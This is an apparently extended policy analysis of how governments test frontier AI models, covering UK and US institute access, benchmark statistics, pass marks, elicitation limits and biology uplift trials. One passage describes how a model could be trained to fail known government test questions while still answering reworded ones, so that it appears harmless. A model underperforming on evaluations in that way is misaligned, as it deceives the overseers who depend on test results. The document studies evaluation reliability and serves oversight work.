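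In September 2026 UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that an official said the US government wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request.

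Anthropic appears to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organizations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. It declined to comment on the request, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, from the Greek outlet enikos.gr.

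OpenAI also declined to comment. It had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, but it is unclear whether it withheld its next models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that those models came out on September 22, the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. UK AISI can at least use a public model as a customer would, but this is the shallowest kind of access.

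The policy had changed by October 12. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would again be able to test leading models before release and was already testing some of the latest, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan had lobbied for the change. When asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

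In November UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra days before OpenAI released it, so by December the arrangement was working with at least one of the two companies. Narayan had promised access before release, which doesn't necessarily mean access at the same time as American testers. If a developer allows five working days for testing and the Americans use the first three, the British have only two left.

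| Need | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Versions with safeguards reduced or removed; some details of filters | Similar, but the US government can interfere |
| Time before release | Depends on the developer | A week or less in several known cases |
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan | About $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Small but highly regarded | More than three times as many |
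| Secure facilities | Agreements allow classified tests | Builds its own test networks |
| Power to demand access | None | None |
| Publication | Mostly halted since June 2026 | Publishes results for named models |

Regulators in the European Union and China have more legal power, but in most countries testing is the weak point. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. It found that most had set up institutions to deal with AI risks, but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying what companies tell them.

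### Where the tester should sit

The case for keeping CAISI at NIST is that a civilian institute can share findings with researchers and the public. Analysts cited by the Hindustan Times doubted that this sharing would continue if security agencies gained more control. Developers also know CAISI and seem to trust it. In June, OpenAI asked the government to give the center more money and responsibilities. That is an endorsement of its technical skill, but a company may also prefer a tester that can't block its products.

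NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, is less suited to housing a government tester, because it exists to promote economic growth and a bad test result could hurt some of the country's most valuable companies. For this reason, some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, the Department of War or the State Department. Energy is the strongest candidate because it already has national security facilities and agreements with AI companies on supercomputers. It could probably run classified tests of weapons knowledge more easily than NIST can.

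Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to treating model safety as mainly a national security matter. He argues that this leads to secrecy and diverts attention from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A weapons laboratory might test a model's knowledge of nerve agents very well and never check whether the model deceives its users.

The White House instead wants to bring the testers closer to the decision-makers. An official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for this, according to Reuters. Others argue that being near the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps better funded. CAISI's experience at NIST partly supports them, since officials made major decisions about frontier models in 2026 with little attention to its tests.

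Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the tech industry. The halt on publication suggests the danger is real, although the reported motive was security. UK AISI is also close to political leaders, with an officer who advises the prime minister, but it still publishes unflattering results about named models. Nearly all of those models are foreign, though, so a British minister has less to lose from unflattering results than an American president would.

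A separate agency with its duties written into law would be harder to silence or abolish than CAISI is now. Congress could give its director a fixed term and require the agency to publish at least a summary of each assessment. It could still borrow cleared staff and classified facilities from the Department of Energy. But it would take time to set up, and a president might still appoint a director who wanted to publish very little.

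Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an independent body led by the industry and modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brundage and colleagues favor a market of private auditors, because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the work themselves. Private firms can pay higher salaries than NIST, and the White House can't dismiss their directors.

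But a private auditor that depends on developers for its fees has a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want other ways to pay auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, under standards that need the government's final approval. Officials would need enough expertise to judge the auditors' work, and they would probably still need their own testers for tests that involve weapons secrets.

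David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objects more broadly that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of new models and hold back innovation. The harm from delay is real, but it depends more on how long the tests take and what a developer must do afterwards than on which department employs the testers.

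## How far have the tests been standardised?

A developer whose model fails a test will want to know whether another tester would have reached the same result. Tests can be standardised in their method, tasks and pass mark. The federal crash test for cars standardises all three, with a written procedure, a standard barrier and dummies, and a maximum head-injury score. For frontier AI, governments have written a good deal about method, mostly in drafts. They share few tasks that measure dangerous abilities, and no government appears to have published a score at which a model is too dangerous to release.

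### A common method

NIST's main guidance on testing methods is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks on language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released the first public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31.

The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. First, the evaluator decides what to measure and chooses a benchmark that measures it. Next, the evaluator designs the procedure, runs the test and looks for bugs. Finally, the evaluator analyses and reports the results.

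Suppose CAISI wants to know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. It would first have to decide whether to measure recall of facts or the ability to plan a synthesis, because a model could be good at only one of these. It would then decide how many attempts the model gets at each question and which tools it can use. Finally, it would report the results with a margin of error and claim no more than the questions support.

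NIST doesn't seem to have finished its January draft. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testers, still cited the draft in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators. The guide gives more detail on elicitation than the draft does.

One of the network's most useful recommendations is to tune prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another. A tester who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score will probably overstate the model's ability, because that prompt may have suited those particular questions by chance. Testers should use a handful of questions for exploring and 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings. They should not look at the remaining 20% to 30% until the final run, and should report only the score on those.

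The network also advises testers to score every model's answers in the same way, but it lets them use different prompts for different models when they want each model's best performance. This is sensible because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. But it means two teams can both follow the guide and get different scores because one found a better prompt. Testers are supposed to record every setting they tried and why they dropped any of them, so an outsider could at least find out where the difference came from.

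The guide mainly covers how to run existing question sets that software can mark, and it leaves out most of the tests that a release gate would need. The network excludes red-teaming and other safeguard tests, propensity tests, uplift studies and assessments that need a human expert. It also excludes tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, although it notes that many of the same practices apply to them. The guide gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting results.

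NIST began work on misuse earlier, in NIST AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It sets developers seven objectives, from identifying how a model might be misused to disclosing how they manage the risk.

Some of its advice would make tests considerably stricter. If attackers could put more effort than the testers did into getting the best performance out of a model, the testers should allow for that gap when they interpret the result. If a red team attempts a harmless stand-in for a crime, that task should be at least as easy as the crime. Then, if the team fails, the crime is probably out of reach too, whereas failure at a harder task would show very little.

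This document has apparently stalled. NIST released the second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the order that had called for such guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that comments closed on March 15, 2025, and lists no later step. In March 2026, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page still described the document as a second public draft.

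NIST is working on other testing standards, but they also concern method. In August 2026 it released a draft of NIST AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the four-stage procedure, which organizations can use to build assessments suited to their own needs. Two organizations that follow it will therefore probably end up with different tests. NIST has also outlined a testing standard for the international bodies ISO and IEC. It plans to give a draft to the American committee that works with them, after which it will have no special say over the result.

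| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Managing misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026 |
| Network guide | Running automated benchmarks, for outside evaluators | Published July 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Building custom assessments | First draft, August 2026 |
| NIST guidance on uplift studies | Comparing people with and without a model | First draft, November 2026 |

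### What an average score leaves out

Even a well-run benchmark can hide differences that matter for safety. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to measure reliability separately. The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail.

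Two agents can both score 70% in different ways. One might solve the same seven tasks out of ten every time and never solve the other three, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. A business would probably prefer the first agent, because it could learn which tasks not to give the agent. An attacker who can retry would prefer the second, because with five independent tries per task it would solve 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%, of the tasks, while the first would still solve only 70%.

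A tester who reports only the average would rate the two agents as equally dangerous. The Princeton researchers therefore want evaluators to repeat every task and report both the worst outcomes and how much the results vary. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

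### More tries or more questions?

Repeating each task also makes the average score more precise, but only up to a point. NIST published a report on this problem in February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes between two things a score can measure. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions like them.

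A safety tester nearly always wants generalized accuracy, which covers questions beyond those in the test, because attackers will ask their own questions. But its margin of error is wider than that of accuracy on the test questions alone, since the tester might have happened to pick questions that are easy for this model.

The size of each margin depends on two kinds of variation. *Within-question variance*, *W*, measures how much the model's score on one question changes from try to try. *Between-question variance*, *B*, measures how much its average score differs from one question to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how they combine. If the model gets *k* tries at each of *n* questions, the variance of its mean score is

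- *W*/(*nk*) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy
- *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*) as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Extra tries reduce only the part of the variance that contains *W*, while extra questions reduce both parts.

On a 200-question test, a model that gets about 80% of its answers right might have a *B* of 0.12 and a *W* of 0.04. With one try per question, benchmark accuracy then has a variance of 0.04/200, or 0.0002, and a margin of about 2.8 percentage points. Generalized accuracy has a variance of 0.16/200, or 0.0008, and a margin of about 5.5 points.

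| Test | Answers to mark | Margin for these questions | Margin for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 try each | 200 | ±2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| 200 questions, 10 tries each | 2,000 | ±0.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| 200 questions, unlimited tries | Unlimited | 0 | ±4.8 points |
| 2,000 questions, 1 try each | 2,000 | ±0.9 points | ±1.8 points |

Ten tries per question make the score very precise for those 200 questions. But if a developer quoted ±0.9 as the margin for its model's knowledge of chemistry, that margin would be more than five times too narrow. Spending the same 2,000 answers on 2,000 different questions would reduce the real margin to ±1.8. Testers will be tempted to repeat questions because writing good new ones takes more work, but no number of repeats can remove the uncertainty that comes from using only 200 questions.

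Differences between questions account for 75% of the total variance in the example, which is fairly typical. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) reports shares of 59% to 95% on a programming benchmark. Unlimited tries would narrow the margin for generalized accuracy by only about 23% at the low end of that range and by less than 3% at the high end.

The extra questions have to differ in more than wording. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 school mathematics problems translated into ten languages, which makes 2,500 questions. A model that can solve a problem in French can often solve it in German too. After allowing for this, Miller found a margin of error almost twice as wide as the usual formula gives, so the 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 unrelated ones. A tester who used software to reword 200 chemistry questions in ten ways each would have the same problem.

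The network's advice on splitting the questions also makes the reported score less precise. If a tester has 200 questions and keeps a quarter of them for the final run, the score is based on 50, and the margin of error for generalized accuracy grows to about ±11 points. To finish with 200 unseen questions, the tester would need to start with 800. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that testers with a very large set wouldn't need to use such a large share for tuning. But most tests of dangerous knowledge aren't very large, because few people can write the questions.

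Better statistics can extract somewhat more information from a small test. Keller and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers of 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks, estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This gave narrower margins of error than simple averages but required more assumptions about how difficulty varies. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. A benchmark labelled "expert level" may therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model, and the label is little help in comparing a high score with an expert's ability.

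### A common set of tasks

Testers who share a set of tasks can compare models directly and split the cost of writing the questions. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program that could eventually host many such sets. According to NIST's road map (2026), anyone with a suitable dataset can propose a task, and developers can volunteer their models. NIST keeps the data hidden from developers, runs the tests and posts the scores on a public leaderboard with their margins of error.

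NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* list three tests at launch, covering quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices used in some quantum computers), genomics data and events in videos. None of them concerns catastrophic risk, and the program started with results from one model. NIST hopes to add hundreds more tests, but for now it warns that a model's results on these tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to others. AITE has some of what a common safety test would need, such as secret data, uniform scoring and a public record. But NIST would still need someone to supply the dangerous tasks, and developers could decline to take part.

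DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026, is much closer to a safety test. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for businesses and governments, developed it with CAISI under a research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose the subject. Experts selected 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesizing molecules, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one.

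Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the 600 questions. The models answered roughly 50% correctly on average, and the best got about 67%. As an estimate of accuracy on similar questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the gap between the best models and the average is too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

The scores are harder to interpret as a measure of danger. A 67% score could mean that a model knows more than most chemists or less than a good student with a search engine, depending on how those people would do on the same questions. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice, which can't be measured by marking the model's answers. Knowing more chemistry would also make a model more useful to a drug company, so a low score has a drawback too.

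The results on refusals may be more useful to a government. Models' assessments of how serious a dual-use question was often differed from experts', and models usually answered even when they identified the information as open to misuse. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This suggests the refusals were poorly matched to the danger, however capable the model was.

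A shared set of tasks also goes out of date, as UK AISI's simulated networks did. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information. Models' recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks, which in theory are more relevant to real-world risk.

One way to standardise the tests is to keep the same scale of measurement and let the tasks change. Ellison and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each task is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Exam boards use the same method to keep grades comparable when they change the questions each year. Testers could retire old tasks and add harder ones, as long as enough models had attempted both sets to link them. UK AISI and CAISI already place models on a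 single scale of hacking ability.

### Why testers keep the questions secret

Both AITE and DualChem use questions that developers haven't seen. If a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a model can work out the answers to half of the questions, but has memorized the answers to 30% of them. It would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, instead of 50%. On DualChem, this would take an average model almost to the top.

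Leaked test questions can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. A model that has memorized the answers will score too high, which could make governments too careful. But a developer that needs a low score could train the model to refuse the known questions or answer them badly, and leave the rest of its knowledge untouched. The model would then look harmless on the government's chemistry test, while an attacker who worded the questions differently would get full answers.

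Test questions are hard to keep secret. When testers send them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record them. An agreement can forbid this, but testers would struggle to check that the developer is complying. Testers could avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers, but they would need a copy of the weights, which developers guard closely. The safest course is probably to assume that a set of questions leaks a little with each use and to keep writing new ones.

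Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. The Princeton researchers found that τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer service tasks, marked some correct solutions as wrong, so agents that had confidently solved those tasks looked overconfident. Because the tasks were public, the researchers could check them and keep only the ones they had verified. The agents' scores for predicting their own success then improved in almost every case. If 30 of DualChem's answers (5%) were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score 95%, and outside chemists would be unable to detect the errors.

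A more basic mistake would be to ask about the wrong things. A set of well-written chemistry questions might skip the step where people who try to make a weapon usually fail. Experts would need to read the questions to notice the omission, and they might disagree about which step it is. Governments could reduce this problem without giving up secrecy by letting vetted outside scientists inspect the whole set and by publishing retired questions, except those that are too dangerous. Statistical estimates of each question's difficulty can also help testers spot faulty questions, and governments could publish these estimates without revealing the questions.

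### A common pass mark

Even if a government and every developer agreed on the test method and tasks, the government would still need a rule for deciding which models are safe to release. China's content standard has pass marks, but they concern whether a model's answers are acceptable. The United States has a threshold for hacking ability, but it is classified. Under the European code, the company itself explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

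The American guidance also leaves the decision to the developer. In its draft NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to record why they judged that a release fell within "the organization's risk tolerances". Each organization sets its own tolerances, so one company could release a model that another would hold back after the same test result. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to make the policy decisions based on DualChem, and the reported results don't include a limit.

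Developers set their own limits in different ways. Anthropic describes its threshold for biological weapons in words, as a model that can substitute for scarce human experts. This is close to the harm people worry about, but careful readers could disagree about whether a model has reached it. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies' frameworks are often vague too.

Another approach is to compare a new model with those already available. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does this for a programming model from Meta. One of its tests was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that someone could use for weapons. The set has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry.

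| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 |

Meta concludes in its report that the model is on par with or below similarly capable open models. There is a good argument for this comparison, since a weaker model adds little danger if an attacker can already download one with more knowledge of biology. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise limited its misuse guidance to the *additional* risk that a model introduces.

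But comparing a new model with existing ones can't show whether the existing ones were safe to release. A company that refused to release any model scoring above 75% in biology would have held back all four. The accepted score can also rise gradually. Suppose each new model beats the previous best by 2 points, a difference within the margin of error, and its developer calls it "on par". After five releases, the accepted score would be 10 points higher, though no developer would have reported a meaningful increase in risk.

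A government that wanted an absolute limit would also have to decide who bears the risk of measurement error. Suppose it set the limit at 80% on the 200-question test from the earlier example. A model that could really answer 83% of such questions ought to fail, but about one time in seven it would score below 80% by chance. To be stricter, the government could require a score below about 75%, which a model exactly at the limit would achieve only 5% of the time.

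Safer models would often fail under that rule. A model with a true rate of 77% is under the limit, but it would fail about 72% of the time. With 2,000 questions, the required score would rise to 78.5% and the same model would pass about 96% of the time. A larger test therefore protects both the public and developers, and governments could justify paying for more questions on those grounds alone.

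NIST AI 800-1 has a similar idea, which it calls a margin of safety. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving a gap between the estimated risk and the level a developer would accept, with a larger gap when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain, but it gives no figures. By contrast, the Princeton researchers point out that aviation regulators require aircraft systems to meet specific reliability targets, set according to how bad the consequences of a failure would be. An equivalent rule for AI would need a way to convert test scores into the probability of a disaster, which nobody has.

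Governments could set a more modest pass mark sooner. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to begin with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or suggest a danger. A government could publish the score that triggers the second step. For example, it could measure how well novices with a search engine do on a secret set of chemistry questions, then require an uplift study for any model that can't be shown to do worse. Officials wouldn't have to know exactly which score makes a model dangerous. Developers of small, weak models could skip the expensive study, but every frontier model would probably score too high to be exempt, and someone would still have to judge the results of its uplift study.

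## What can a passed test show about catastrophic risk?

Suppose a new model scores well below the government's limit on a secret chemistry test and makes no progress in a simulated attack on a power company. Officials then know that the model did badly on those tasks that week, with the prompts and tools the testers gave it. But they want to answer the much broader question of whether releasing the model could lead to a catastrophe.

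### From failed tasks to a safe release

To conclude from these results that the release is safe, officials have to accept five further claims:

- The tasks represent the threat. A model might know little about nerve agents and a lot about sabotaging a chemical plant.
- The testers got the best performance out of the model. A patient attacker may find a better prompt than they did.
- The model and its tools will stay the same. A model that can't analyse DNA sequences in June may get a plug-in for it in September.
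- The safeguards will hold. This matters for every dangerous task that the model can do when nothing stops it.
- Attackers have no easier route. If the testers checked only a difficult way of causing the harm, the model may still help with a simpler one.

If officials were 90% sure of each of the five claims, and their doubts about each were unrelated, they would be only 59% sure (0.9^5) that all five were true. If any claim is false, the passed test no longer rules out a catastrophe, though a catastrophe won't necessarily happen.

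Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change their models and software and people find new uses for them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and each finding to lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true.

Safeguards also change after release. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, though it kept those on subjects such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filters had been stopping too much legitimate work, so the change may have been sensible. But the results of a safeguard test run in July would have been out of date.

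The claim about easier routes is hard to test because testers have to think of the route first. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. If they are right, a model could fail a test of advanced virology and still give an attacker all the help he needs.

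### Why a success proves more than a failure

Breaking into a test network proves that a model can break into that network, barring a bug in the test, but a failed attempt may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out.

For example, testers might think there is a 50% chance that a model can write a certain kind of malware. If it can, their methods have a 60% chance of getting it to do so. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

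(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29, or 29%.

With elicitation methods that work 95% of the time, the same failed test would reduce the chance to about 5%. The reassurance a failure gives therefore depends on the quality of the elicitation, which testers can't measure directly.

Testers can at least measure how much a model's scores improve when they put more effort into the test. When UK AISI raised models' token limit from one million to ten million, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. Performance on mathematics and academic questions rose by about 22% when the limit went up to five million. Scores on one of the software benchmarks kept rising even at ten times the token limit that published evaluations typically use.

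The Decoder reports that newer models gained the most from larger budgets. A tester who keeps the same budget every year will therefore underestimate new models more than old ones, and progress will look slower than it is. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* similarly concludes that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do in hacking.

Even these higher scores are probably too low. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper behind UK AISI's results, used a single, fairly simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and describes its results as a conservative lower bound. METR also treats its measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete as a conservative lower bound. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning the scaffolds for two of the models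 it tested and less on the others, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), and a determined attacker could spend longer.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about the test setup if it leaves that setup out. A government that announces a pass should therefore publish the token limit, the tools and the time the testers had. UK AISI words its findings carefully. When Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network, the institute concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems.

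### How many clean trials would be enough?

Even with perfect elicitation, testers can easily miss a rare event, which is why black-box testing takes so many tries. The same arithmetic limits what a clean run can prove. Imagine that testers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

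(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After a thousand trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people made ten million similar requests after release, the model could comply with 30,000 of them.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in ten million similar uses |
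|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But testers need about three million failure-free trials to show that it is below one in a million.

Three million tests are affordable if each is a short request. At one cent each, they would cost $30,000. Tests of AI agents on long tasks are much more expensive. Three million attempts on UK AISI's hardest network would cost about $500 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. No one could recruit three million volunteers for a laboratory trial.

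The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, which they almost never are. Most real requests are harmless. If one use in 10,000 is malicious, ten million uses include 1,000 malicious ones, and a failure rate of 0.3% would let about three through. That is far fewer than the 30,000 failures expected if the rate applied to all ten million uses, but three may still be too many if the requests are for weapons.

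Attackers also keep rewording their requests until something works, then reuse or share what worked, so their requests aren't a random sample. A trick that appears in none of a million random requests might work nearly every time for people who know it. If testers instead send many variations on a few requests, they have fewer independent trials than the formula assumes, for the same reason that reworded questions add little to a benchmark.

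Real attackers may also have skills that the testers lack. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity that it linked to state institutions of hostile countries, according to The Western Journal's *Anthropic* (2026). Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses. A test with novices or stock questions would reveal little about what such users could do.

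Finally, a failure rate gives every failure the same weight. Princeton University researchers point out that one agent error might put a result in the wrong format while another deletes a company's database. A model that fails once in a million uses could still be unacceptable if that failure helps start an epidemic.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Two reasonable tests of the same danger can give very different answers. The best-known written test in biology is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took. The latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

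Models also help novices with such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use models with novices who had only the internet. Across all its written and coding tasks, accuracy was over 17% with models and about 5% without. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, more than the experts did but only about half what the latest models scored alone. The novices evidently missed much of the information the models could provide.

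*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

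The participants had five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The researchers taught participants safety rules and how to use AI models but gave them no laboratory instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

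| Measure | Novices with models | Novices with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The trial could not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished the core tasks that the success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

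Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Participants with models grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

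### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Experts wrote the benchmark questions, which already contain the right technical terms and details, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Some of the skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

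A later analysis found that the models' failings contributed more to the lack of uplift than the original results suggested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, studied the participants' notebooks and conversations with models. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments before joining them.

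Only 29 people in the group with models had both the right fragments and a method that would work, and up to 41% of them completed the task. The original analysis counted all 56 who had requested the right fragments. Only 12 of those (21%) completed the task, so it looked as if most had failed at the laboratory work, but the notebooks showed that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. People who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might have done worse than 41% with the same plan.

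This matters because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can make up for poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with poorly worded questions, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. Other tools may reduce the need for manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, notes that AI systems have already planned and carried out physical experiments on their own.

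That review still used the 2025 trial as its evidence on novices in the laboratory, though most of the models in the trial were more than a year old by then. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, they also note that there is little research on whether high benchmark scores lead to better work in a real laboratory.

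The delay is hard to avoid. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), reports that four people worked on it for more than a year, and that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. The researcher therefore thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

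The trial also covered only one kind of attacker, novices. A team of trained biologists trying to design a new weapon would need different help, and researchers would find it harder to recruit such teams and decide what counts as success. The participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, steps that might stop a real novice. However, 55% of the novices with only the internet grew cells, far more than the researchers expected. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that inexperience is a weaker barrier than many people assume.

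Even with a clear test result, officials would still have to judge how much a model adds to the risk of an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

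### Loss of control has no standard task

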